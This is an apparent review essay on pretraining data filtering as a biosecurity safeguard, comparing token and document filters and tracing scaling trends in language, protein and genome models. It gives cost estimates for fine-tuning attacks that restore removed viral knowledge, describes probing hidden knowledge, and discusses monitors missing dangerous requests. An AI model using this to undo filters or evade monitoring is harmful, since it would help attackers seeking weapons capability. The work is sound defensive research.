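He also proposed that a developer pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The first would be for the general public, which he expected to be more than 99% of users, and might know as much biology as a first-year PhD student. The developer would train the second further on the removed documents and offer it only to registered users, such as working biologists. This takes much less compute than pretraining a second model. But it depends on a filtered model learning the missing subject fairly easily from the right documents, which would help an attacker with the same documents just as much.

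### Whether good monitoring makes filtering redundant

Wei's point about tools leads to a more general argument against filtering closed-weight models. Suppose a filter kept all the dangerous knowledge out of the weights and left everything else intact. The model could still find the knowledge on the web and reason about it. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to help, or monitor what it does and stop it. But a developer who could do either reliably would not need the filter.

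Let $m$ be the share of dangerous requests that get past the monitoring, and let $h$ be the chance that the model gives real help with a request that gets through. The share of dangerous requests that end in real help is then $m \times h$. Filtering lowers $h$. The argument that filtering is redundant holds if $m$ is already close to zero, or if web search brings $h$ back to its level before filtering.

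Neither assumption is safe at present. O'Brien and colleagues expect input classifiers to reduce successful attacks substantially without stopping them all. If a monitor misses one request in a hundred and filtering halves the chance of real help, an attacker gets real help half as often as with the monitor alone. Search restores $h$ completely only if the knowledge is online, the model can find it, and reading it is as good as having learned it. Having to search also makes an attack easier to notice, because the model has to send queries that its provider can inspect.

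Monitoring also hinders legitimate users. Siddiqui and colleagues cite models that refuse harmless requests as evidence that most of the performance lost in safety training comes from restrictions on capability rather than from alignment itself. This is a conjecture, but a fair comparison would still weigh the research that a filtered model can't do against the research that a classifier wrongly blocks. Neither Wei nor O'Brien had numbers for that comparison.

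When the weights are public or stolen, nobody monitors the attacker's use of the model, so $m$ is 1. O'Brien pointed out that Wei's case for classifiers doesn't apply there. Filtering then has to provide all the protection, while the attacker can connect the model to a search engine or fine-tune it on the missing papers. O'Brien thinks a robust defense for open-weight models would have to keep them from reasoning about a dangerous subject even when someone supplies the text. Circuit breaking did that in the open-book test until the team fine-tuned the models, and he considers finding a version that survives fine-tuning an unsolved scientific problem.

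## Whether filtering weakens or strengthens as models grow

O'Brien and colleagues trained all their filtered models at one size, 6.9 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether filtering weakens or strengthens as models grow. It could weaken because a larger model learns more from each document it reads, including the few that a filter misses. It could also strengthen because an unfiltered model of the same size learns more from the documents the filter removes, which could widen the gap between the two.

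Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured the effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in January 2026. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closest subject to keep. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, but not public health, psychiatry or nonmedical genetics. The models trained on web pages selected for educational value, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

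### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop each document whole. This works poorly for medicine because many documents mention it in passing. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. A token filter can remove a sentence about a vaccine from an article on farming and leave the rest.

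Training a token filter requires text with a label on every token, which hardly exists. The researchers made some using an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. One Claude model described each feature in words, another picked out the medical descriptions, and a quality check left 600 features.

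Rathi and Radford labeled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four standard deviations above their average, or if it activated one of them at all and stood next to a token already labeled medical. They repeated the second rule until nothing changed, so that all of "insert the catheter" got the label and not only the last word.

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so a small classifier trained on 8.2 million labeled tokens replaced it. The classifier sits on top of two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because "virus" could belong to virology or to computer security, depending on the words before and after it. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages. The document classifier scored higher, 0.941, but made a worse filter because even a correct decision about a page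 applies to every sentence on it.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of keeping the labeled tokens from teaching the model anything. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words, but training ignores how well it predicts them:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The medical words remain in the context, so the model can still learn something from the ordinary text that follows them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

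The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. On health questions that people had typed into search engines, the token-filtered models gave correct answers up to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on subjects less related to medicine.

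The models could still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing more everyday requests. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. Other groups had found that filtering out toxic text can make safety training less effective. Rathi and Radford suggest that an unfamiliar subject is easier for a model to recognize than toxic text, which is made up of words the model has seen in other settings.

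### The compute slowdown

In symbols, if a filtered model takes compute $C$ to train and an unfiltered one matches its medical loss with compute $C_0$, the compute slowdown is

$$S(C) = \frac{C}{C_0}.$$

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on a related way of removing capabilities, explains why researchers convert loss into compute. Lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes far less compute than lowering it from 3 to 2, so the same gap in loss can correspond to very different amounts of compute at different model sizes.

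Training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter and each token. A model with 1.8 billion parameters and 36 billion tokens of text therefore takes

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of about 7,000 for token removal at this size, so

$$C_0 \approx \frac{3.9 \times 10^{20}}{7000} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP}.$$

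At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. So the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text no better than an unfiltered model about one-eightieth its size. For document filtering, the slowdown was a factor of about 30, which corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

The 61-million-parameter model took about $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, eight times the $C_0$ for token removal. The figure of 7,000 therefore depends on how loss behaves in very small models, and is less reliable than the finding that token filtering does much better than document filtering.

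The slowdown grew with model size, and other researchers have since found a similar trend. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained filtered and unfiltered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The filtered models' training data kept virology but left out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For each filtered model, the team calculated the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model of the same size needed to reach the same loss. This fraction fell as models grew on the removed subjects but stayed close to 1 on the subjects that were kept. The trend is less certain for the largest models, because the team trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above.

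Roland and colleagues suggest a reason the gap widens as models grow. A small model lowers its loss on any subject mostly by learning how English or code works in general, which it can do from the text that remains after filtering. A large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement on cybersecurity has to come from text about cybersecurity, which filtering removes. This is a conjecture, but it fits both sets of results and gives some reason to expect the gap to keep widening.

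Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical experiment at four sizes from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, with less clear results. They measured the models' loss on correct answers to medical questions, which is higher when a model predicts those answers less well. Document filtering raised this loss by 1.24 to 1.39 at every size, with no trend. Token filtering raised it by 2.39 in the smallest model and 3.04 in the largest, but they removed 20% of tokens at the largest size and 15% at the others, so the stricter filter may explain part of that difference.

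A constant gap in loss is compatible with a growing slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute. But the constant gap also implies that the document-filtered models improved at medical questions about as much as the unfiltered models, which almost certainly got better as they grew.

### Relative and absolute capability

The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that used less compute, but that comparison doesn't matter to an attacker. If a model needs a certain level of knowledge to help with a weapon, that level doesn't depend on how far ahead the best unfiltered models are.

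Suppose an unfiltered model reaches the dangerous level with training compute $C_T$. If loss tracks the dangerous knowledge, a filtered model trained with compute $C$ stays below that level only as long as $C_0 < C_T$, which means

$$S(C) > \frac{C}{C_T}.$$

A developer who trains with a thousand times $C_T$ therefore needs a slowdown above 1,000. The slowdown has to grow at least in proportion to compute, or the filtered model's knowledge will keep rising toward the threshold.

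The scaling curves show whether it does. Rathi and Radford model loss as a power of compute. Write the loss on medical text as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $bC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$C_0 \propto C^{\beta/\alpha}, \qquad S(C) \propto C^{1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the slowdown grows with compute. But as long as $\beta$ is above zero, $C_0$ grows too, and larger filtered models still have more medical knowledge. Their knowledge stops growing only if $\beta$ is zero, because extra compute then doesn't lower the loss.

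Rathi and Radford describe their filtered models as scaling worse on medicine, because the models' loss on medical text follows a power law with a smaller exponent than the unfiltered models' loss. Over the sizes they trained, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened, but the filtered models still slowly improved at medicine. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Scaling up improved predictions about viruses even after filtering, though by about a third as much as without it.

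The size at which a filtered model catches up with an unfiltered one depends heavily on how slowly $C_0$ rises with compute. Document filtering, for example, has a slowdown of 30 at 1.8 billion parameters, so a filtered model's $C_0$ would have to rise by a factor of 30 to match the medical knowledge of the unfiltered model of that size. If $\beta/\alpha$ were 0.5, compute would have to rise by $30^2$, or 900 times, which at 20 tokens per parameter means a model with 54 billion parameters. If the ratio were 0.2, compute would have to rise by $30^5$, and the model would need about 9 trillion parameters. These ratios are only illustrations, but they show that knowing $\beta$ matters more for a safety case than knowing the slowdown at any one size. Even a slowdown of 7,000 only measures how well the filter works compared with no filter, and isn't enough to determine how large a filtered model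 can safely become.

Two models with equal loss on medical text can also differ in usefulness. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model writes and reasons far better than an unfiltered 22-million-parameter model, so it might do more with the same limited medical knowledge. The condition on $S(C)$ is therefore probably too lenient.

### Fine-tuning larger models

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers from PubMed until each matched the medical loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. For every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to do this. The share fell fastest for RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as many and undoing token removal took 13 times as many, though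 the paper elsewhere gives the largest advantage as 10 times.

RMU was less robust than token removal, even though its model started with a medical loss about three times as high. That loss fell steeply within a couple of steps. RMU leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, and a larger model has more of it to uncover, so it makes sense that RMU would weaken faster than filtering as models grow.

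An attack that takes a smaller share of pretraining compute doesn't necessarily take less compute. Pretraining compute rises about 870-fold between the 61-million and the 1.8-billion-parameter model, so even if the share fell a hundredfold, the attack would take almost nine times as much compute. Token counts are more useful than shares because an attacker has to pay for compute and collect the tokens. Glarou and Jaggi report token counts for the same kind of attack. Their RMU models were also trained on document-filtered data, so the last column shows the two methods combined.

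| Parameters (millions) | Document filtering (tokens) | Token filtering (tokens) | Document filtering and RMU (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 |
| 224 | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 |
| 521 | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 |
| 1,030 | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 |

The number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell by about a quarter while pretraining text grew ninefold, so that number fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining text. Most of the apparent weakening comes from the growth in pretraining text. Token filtering took more tokens to undo as models grew, although the largest increase again coincides with the stricter filter. Glarou and Jaggi's own proposal, adding active suppression during pretraining, scaled much better than any of these.

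In one group's largest model, token filtering held up under attack only 2.2 times as long as document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly nine at 1.8 billion parameters. The two groups used different optimizers, filters and model sizes, so token filtering probably does resist attack longer, but how much longer is uncertain.

Roland and colleagues instead fixed the amount of fine-tuning data available to the attacker, at about half a million tokens from each removed subject. Fine-tuning recovered much of the lost performance in small models, but less and less as models grew, until it had almost no effect. This looks more favorable for filtering than Glarou and Jaggi's result, where 100,000 tokens undid document filtering in a billion-parameter model.

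The difference may arise because Glarou and Jaggi's models still had to learn the vocabulary and format of scientific papers during the attack. Roland and colleagues included ordinary scientific papers in every model's training text, processed in the same way as the papers on the removed subjects, so their models had little left to learn about style during fine-tuning. If so, Roland and colleagues' attack is the better measure of missing knowledge, though half a million tokens is a small amount of data for a determined attacker.

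Recovery in these attacks, like the slowdown, is measured relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, which is a problem because that target rises as models grow. An attacker who needs only a fixed amount of knowledge could stop before full recovery, and a larger filtered model starts closer to that fixed level. The number of tokens needed to reach a dangerous level could therefore fall with scale even if the number needed for full recovery rises. None of these studies measured how many tokens it takes to reach a fixed level. The relative trend isn't universal either, since Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover.

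### Errors in the labels

Filtering depends on accurate labels, and critics often object that nobody can label a huge corpus accurately. Rathi and Radford tested how much errors matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random and training models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with the labels it had learned from on about 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its decisions raises that to about 19%. The slowdown from filtering fell as a power of the error rate, so the first few added errors reduced it the most.

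They found that lowering a poor classifier's threshold, the score above which it removes a token, partly compensates for its errors. The classifier then catches nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. If it removes 99.9% of the medical text and 80% of the biology text, a large enough model can still learn biology well from the remaining fifth, but has very little medical text to learn from. In their experiments, filtering more aggressively brought large enough models closer to the ideal of knowing everything except medicine. It also made models worse at everything else for their size, so a developer with a poor classifier needs a larger training run to make up the loss.

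The remedy relies on large models learning a lot from little text, which is also the main reason to worry about the text that a filter misses. The remedy works only if the threshold removes far more of the forget domain than of related subjects. A filter can't separate the two in virology papers that are both useful to vaccine researchers and dangerous, and a low threshold would remove all of those papers.

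Random errors are also easier to tolerate than systematic ones. A filter that misses 1% of tokens at random leaves mostly isolated words, but one that misses 1% because it never recognizes a particular technique leaves complete explanations of that technique in the training data. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* could fail this way. Rathi and Radford's experiment with flipped labels doesn't cover such failures.

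Rathi and Radford have some evidence that token classifiers can correct bad training labels. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, though the filters built from it fell further behind as models grew. They also trained a strong token classifier on the decisions of a much weaker one, and it became more accurate than its teacher, while document classifiers didn't improve on theirs. This matters for frontier models because Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer training the most capable model in the world has no better model to do the labeling.

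Missing labels are a bigger problem. Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models with labels on only half the data, and the filter treated everything unlabeled as harmless. On the subjects the filter was meant to remove, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Catching half of the relevant text achieved very little, much as OpenAI found when it halved some of gpt-oss's biology data.

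Filtering is also much less effective when it starts late. When Rathi and Radford began loss masking only after 40% of training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they began at the start. A developer who filters only the later stages of training, as Moonshot may have done with cybersecurity text, should expect much weaker results than filtering from the start would give.

### From 1.8 billion parameters to the frontier

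Rathi and Radford's largest model is very small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 60 times as much compute to train each of their models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at around 3 trillion parameters, is more than 1,600 times larger than Rathi and Radford's. Extrapolating a trend that far would be risky even if the researchers agreed on it.

One reason this trend might not continue is that a filter with the same miss rate lets through more text as the corpus grows. If a fifth of a corpus is medical and the filter misses 1% of that, it would miss 72 million medical tokens in the 36 billion used to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, it would miss 40 billion, more than the smaller model's entire training corpus. Although the share missed is the same, a model trained on the larger corpus would have far more medical text to learn from. To keep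 the amount constant, the developer would have to reduce the miss rate by the same factor as the corpus grows.

Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that filtering could become more effective as models grow, then less effective. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of documents the filter missed, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. Even then, they think filtering would still be useful for a monitored model, because the model would have to reason at length about the missing subject, which gives the monitor more to detect. They call for experiments on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

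A decisive study would train filtered and unfiltered models at five or more sizes, up to at least several tens of billions of parameters, using the same filter throughout. It would report the filtered models' own scaling curve, with the uncertainty in its exponent, and their scores on a fixed test of the removed subject. The researchers would fit the curve to the smaller models and use it to predict the largest one's performance. If the largest filtered model did clearly better on the removed subject than predicted, this would be the first sign of the reversal that Rathi and Radford describe. The study should also train some models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since O'Brien and colleagues already used about 80. It should record how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needs to reach the same fixed score.

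Nobody has published such a study because it would take so much compute. One model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 26 times as much compute as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, and the study would need at least two. Large AI companies routinely train models this size, and several already filter their data, so they could run the comparison far more easily than any academic group.

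## Evidence from models of proteins and genomes

Models of proteins and genomes are much smaller than the largest chatbots, so researchers can pretrain many of them with different filters. A protein model learns from chains of amino acids and a genome model from the letters of DNA, much as a language model learns from text. Evo 2, a well-known genome model, learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on about 9 trillion letters from all domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or to propose new sequences. The models could speed up vaccine design, but they might also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

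Developers of protein and genome models usually publish the weights, so they can't monitor what users do. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, call data filtering the default safeguard for these models. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans) from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences found only in viruses and everything from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins.

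Protein and genome data are easier to filter than text. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove viral sequences by label and hardly needs a classifier. An attacker can use the same labels to find and download the missing sequences. Experiments on models trained with this data therefore test filtering when both the labels and the attacker's data are unusually good.

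### Five sizes and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues pretrained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their full training set had about 49.5 million protein sequences. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viral families that infect humans, 0.11% of the set. The next removed all viral families that infect eukaryotes (0.26%), and the third removed all viruses (0.88%). The broadest also removed nonviral proteins whose sequences resemble viral ones, which brought the total to 4.8%. At 3 billion parameters, the team had the resources to train only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

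The researchers tested the models in three ways. First, they hid one amino acid at a time and measured the model's loss in predicting it from the rest of the protein. Second, they had the model rank many variants of a protein by how well each would work, and compared its ranking with one based on laboratory measurements. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Third, they checked whether the model's internal activity revealed which parts of a protein that are far apart in its sequence touch when it folds.

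The table shows how much worse the models did on viral proteins after filtering. The last column gives the extra loss from also removing the nonviral lookalikes.

| Parameters | Increase in loss, all viruses removed | Change in rank correlation, all viruses removed | Further increase in loss, lookalikes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.0007 |
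| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

The gap in loss widened with each increase in model size, as it had for medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The changes in rank correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models. Filtering also made the larger models worse at predicting which parts of viral proteins touch, by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters. It changed the loss on nonviral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any size, so it did very little unintended harm.

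### The filtered models still improve

The filtered model also improved on viral mutations as it grew, but the gap widened because the unfiltered model improved more. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. The filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On nonviral proteins the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231.

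Filtering therefore slowed the models' progress on viruses without stopping it. The confidence interval is too wide for a useful forecast, because a filtered model would reach a dangerous level far sooner if it gained 60% as much as an unfiltered one than if it gained 13% as much.

Longer training would probably widen the gap further. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. In the 650-million-parameter models, loss on viral proteins fell over the last third of training by 0.037 with no filter and by 0.010 with the broadest filter, so the filtered model was still improving on viral proteins even though its training data contained none.

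### Most of the effect comes from one viral family

Among families with enough test proteins to measure, retroviruses account for about 77.5% of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. In the mutation experiments, the rank correlation fell by an average of 0.342 across the six on retroviral proteins, compared with about 0.07 across the other 25 on viral proteins. Those six account for just over half of the total decline across all 31. Retroviruses are the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering reduced the correlation.

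The likely reason is that the unfiltered model predicted retroviral proteins better than those of any other family, so it had more predictive ability to lose. In the two largest models, filtering tended to worsen predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well.

The average effect is therefore a poor guide to the viruses that motivate the filter. Pathogens on official biosecurity control lists made up about 15% of the viral test proteins but accounted for less than 6% of the increase in loss at 650 million parameters. The filter had little ability to remove on these pathogens because ESM-2 does worse on viral proteins than other protein models do. A stronger design might lose more from filtering, and a developer would also have more reason to filter it.

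The narrow filters had a large effect for the amount of data they removed. At 650 million parameters, removing sequences from human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the total, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, while removing 42 times as many sequences raised it by 0.161. The model therefore learns much of what it knows about viruses from a tiny part of its data. This suggests that rarity alone gives little protection, which weakens an argument in *Protein Set Transformer*. That paper describes a model trained on viral proteins and judges its biosecurity risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans, which it expects to limit their influence on the model.

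### Learning about viruses from other organisms

A model trained without data on viruses could still learn about them from data on their hosts. Viral and host proteins fold by the same physics, some viral genes resemble host genes, and many host genomes contain remnants of old viral infections.

The broadest filter in the protein experiment tests part of this. Removing the nonviral lookalikes made almost no difference to the two smallest models, but at 3 billion parameters it raised the loss by another 0.086, one and a half times the increase from removing the viruses themselves. Larger models evidently learned more from the lookalikes. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that adjacent knowledge matters more as models grow. In this experiment, the researchers could identify the adjacent material and delete it with little effect on the loss on nonviral proteins.

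In the two largest models, filtering hurt predictions of a viral protein's fitness (roughly, how well it does its job) more than predictions of its stability. This may be because stability depends mainly on general folding rules, which a model can learn from any protein.

Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measured mutations in nonviral proteins only. Its rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. The same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap on a second set of viral experiments, which were less closely related to the training data. The model had probably become better at judging mutations in general. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same fine-tuning, and it stayed 0.091 ahead.

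Most of the filter's effect survived when the filtered model was compared with the unfiltered one, but against a fixed standard, training on ordinary data that no filter would remove had restored much of the lost ability. An inability argument has to use the fixed standard, so anyone making one would need to test the model both before and after harmless fine-tuning.

The evidence from genome models is more ambiguous. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models of DNA and RNA on tasks that include assigning a virus to its taxonomic group and predicting its host. One of them, AIDO.DNA-7B, had no viral sequences in its training data. On classifying viruses from genera missing from the labeled examples, its F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 69.9 out of 100, compared with 75.9 for a model trained specifically on viruses and 58.5 for the largest Evo 2 model.

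Ye and colleagues suggest that the model learned from viral remnants in host genomes. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Several other models trained without viral data did very badly, with scores as low as 9, so the remnants can't be enough by themselves.

The result is also weaker evidence about filtering than it looks, because every model got some help from viral data. The researchers trained a small classifier on top of each model using labeled viral sequences. A much simpler supervised network scored 66.1 on the same task, less than four points below AIDO.DNA-7B, so most of AIDO.DNA-7B's score may reflect what a classifier can learn from the labeled examples. Recognizing which family a virus belongs to is also very different from predicting which mutations would make it more dangerous. A fair test would remove the remnants from the host genomes, retrain the model, and see whether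 its score fell, much as the protein experiment did with lookalikes.

### Training the viruses back in

To measure how much training recovery takes, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

At 3 billion parameters, restoring the loss on viral proteins took 14 to 24 exaFLOP, where one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations. The team estimated that this would take 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a standard AI chip, and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. The estimate excludes the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, which is reasonable because most of them are public. Recovering the ability to rank mutations took less compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOP.

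Even these figures are on the high side for the viruses that matter most, because they describe recovery on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, recovery on proteins from pathogens on the control lists took less than half as much compute.

The recovered model was a good substitute for the unfiltered one. After the team trained both on the same mutation data, their average correlations on viral proteins differed by no more than 0.001. Recovery made the models slightly worse on nonviral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

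Restoring the loss took more compute in larger models. The next table gives the compute that Maiwald and colleagues report. The number of tokens follows from their formula for compute and the points at which they scored the models.

| Parameters | Compute (exaFLOP) | Fine-tuning tokens (billions) | Share of pretraining tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | at most 0.13 | at most 0.04 |
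| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.08–0.13 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 | 0.29–0.33 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 | 0.25–0.42 |

Up to 650 million parameters, larger models clearly needed more tokens. The table doesn't show whether the 3-billion-parameter model needed more than the 650-million-parameter model, because the smaller model's range lies entirely inside the larger model's. Compute still rose, since each token takes about four times as much compute to process in the larger model. For ranking mutations, the number of tokens probably rose between the two sizes, from 0.13–0.26 billion to 0.26–0.39 billion.

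### Why the trend differs from the one in language models

Maiwald and colleagues point out that their result runs contrary to that of Rathi and Radford, whose larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to recover. Much of the disagreement comes from the denominator. Let $R(N)$ be the number of tokens needed to restore a model with $N$ parameters, and $D(N)$ the number it was pretrained on. The share is

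$$\frac{R(N)}{D(N)}.$$

Every protein model was trained on about 315 billion tokens, so $D$ is constant and the share rises whenever $R$ does. The language models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the share falls unless $R$ grows at least as fast as $N$.

In the protein models, $R$ grew two- to fivefold from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, while $N$ grew twentyfold. If pretraining text had grown in proportion to model size, with the same values of $R$, the share would have fallen by a factor of 4 to 10. This is only a rough check, because smaller models trained on less text would have had different gaps to close. But the two results conflict much less than they seem to.

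In the protein models, the number of tokens needed for recovery still rose with model size. This may be because the smallest models had almost nothing to recover, since filtering had raised their loss by only 0.006. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. They found that larger models did learn faster from the same amount of fine-tuning, but also had more to recover.

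The experiments also differ in design. ESM-2 fills in a hidden amino acid using the sequence on both sides of it, while the language models predict each token using only the tokens before it. Some of the language models' recovery may only reflect the style of medical papers. The protein study had only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs could affect the trend. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

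As with the language models, the target for full recovery rises with model size. Larger filtered protein models start with lower loss on viral proteins and improve more per step of fine-tuning. They should therefore need fewer viral sequences to reach a given level of ability, although they may need more compute to process them.

### Evo 2 and the missing comparison

The experiments on Evo 2 used a model that people can download but lacked a proper control. The model's developers did not release an otherwise identical model also trained on the excluded viruses, so nobody can say how much ability the filter removed or when fine-tuning has restored all of it.

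Black and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and held back 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Random guessing among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4.

On the held-out viruses, the original model had a median perplexity of 3.83, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning on human viruses lowered this to 3.55 and fine-tuning on bacterial viruses lowered it to 3.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model fine-tuned on human viruses reached 2.16 on the viruses it had trained on, so it seems to have learned those genomes well but little that carried over to others.

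They also tested whether the models could tell which mutations would help an unseen virus escape the immune system. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so 0.5 is chance. The original model and the control did no better than chance. The copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and a model built for the purpose scored 0.8. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning can restore some useful ability, and an attacker would do better with the specialized model. The team had to shorten the stretch of DNA that Evo 2 could read at once, which may have reduced its performance.

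In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the same version of Evo 2 with a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval. They first measured how well fine-tuning carries over between related viruses. When they trained on most species in a genus, the model's perplexity on a held-out species fell to the level of harmless DNA within 50 steps, which took less than one H100-hour. Getting fine-tuning to carry over to a different genus in the same family was much harder. In one family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

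So a filter gives little protection if it removes one species but leaves its close relatives in the training data. Removing a whole family forces the attacker to find sequences fairly close to the virus of interest. In the protein models, too, filtering some viral families had little effect on the others. Maiwald and colleagues see this as encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on selected pathogens. Such restrictions would do little about sequences that are already public.

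Fine-tuning for about 29 H100-hours raised Evo 2's average rank correlation from 0.034 to 0.164 on predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. That brought it close to ESM-2, which Wei and colleagues used as their unfiltered comparison. But ESM-2 is a protein model with a different design and different training data, and its results on viruses are mediocre, so coming close to it doesn't show that Evo 2 recovered what the filter removed.

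Their most surprising result came without fine-tuning Evo 2. They used 5,600 measured mutations to fit a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a measurement from a model's internal activations. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159, about as good as ESM-2's. They conclude that Evo 2's hidden layers already encode dangerous knowledge despite the filter.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the probe itself learned from data on viral mutations and some of its success comes from that data. When the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, Evo 2's result was only 52.8% better than Llama's, so Llama scored about 0.10. Roughly two thirds of Evo 2's score was therefore available without a genome model. The rest may come from general knowledge of how mutations affect genes, which Evo 2 could have learned from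 any organism. Still, the source of the knowledge doesn't matter to someone who wants to use the model, and testing only the model's ordinary output would miss that knowledge.

None of these correlations is high. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe a value of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable malicious use. Evo 2 may be safe for now mainly because genome models are still weak at this task, and no one has measured how much the filter contributes. Evo 2's developers could measure this by pretraining small models of the same design with and without the excluded viruses, and keeping the weights private, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their protein models.

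## Building removal into the training run

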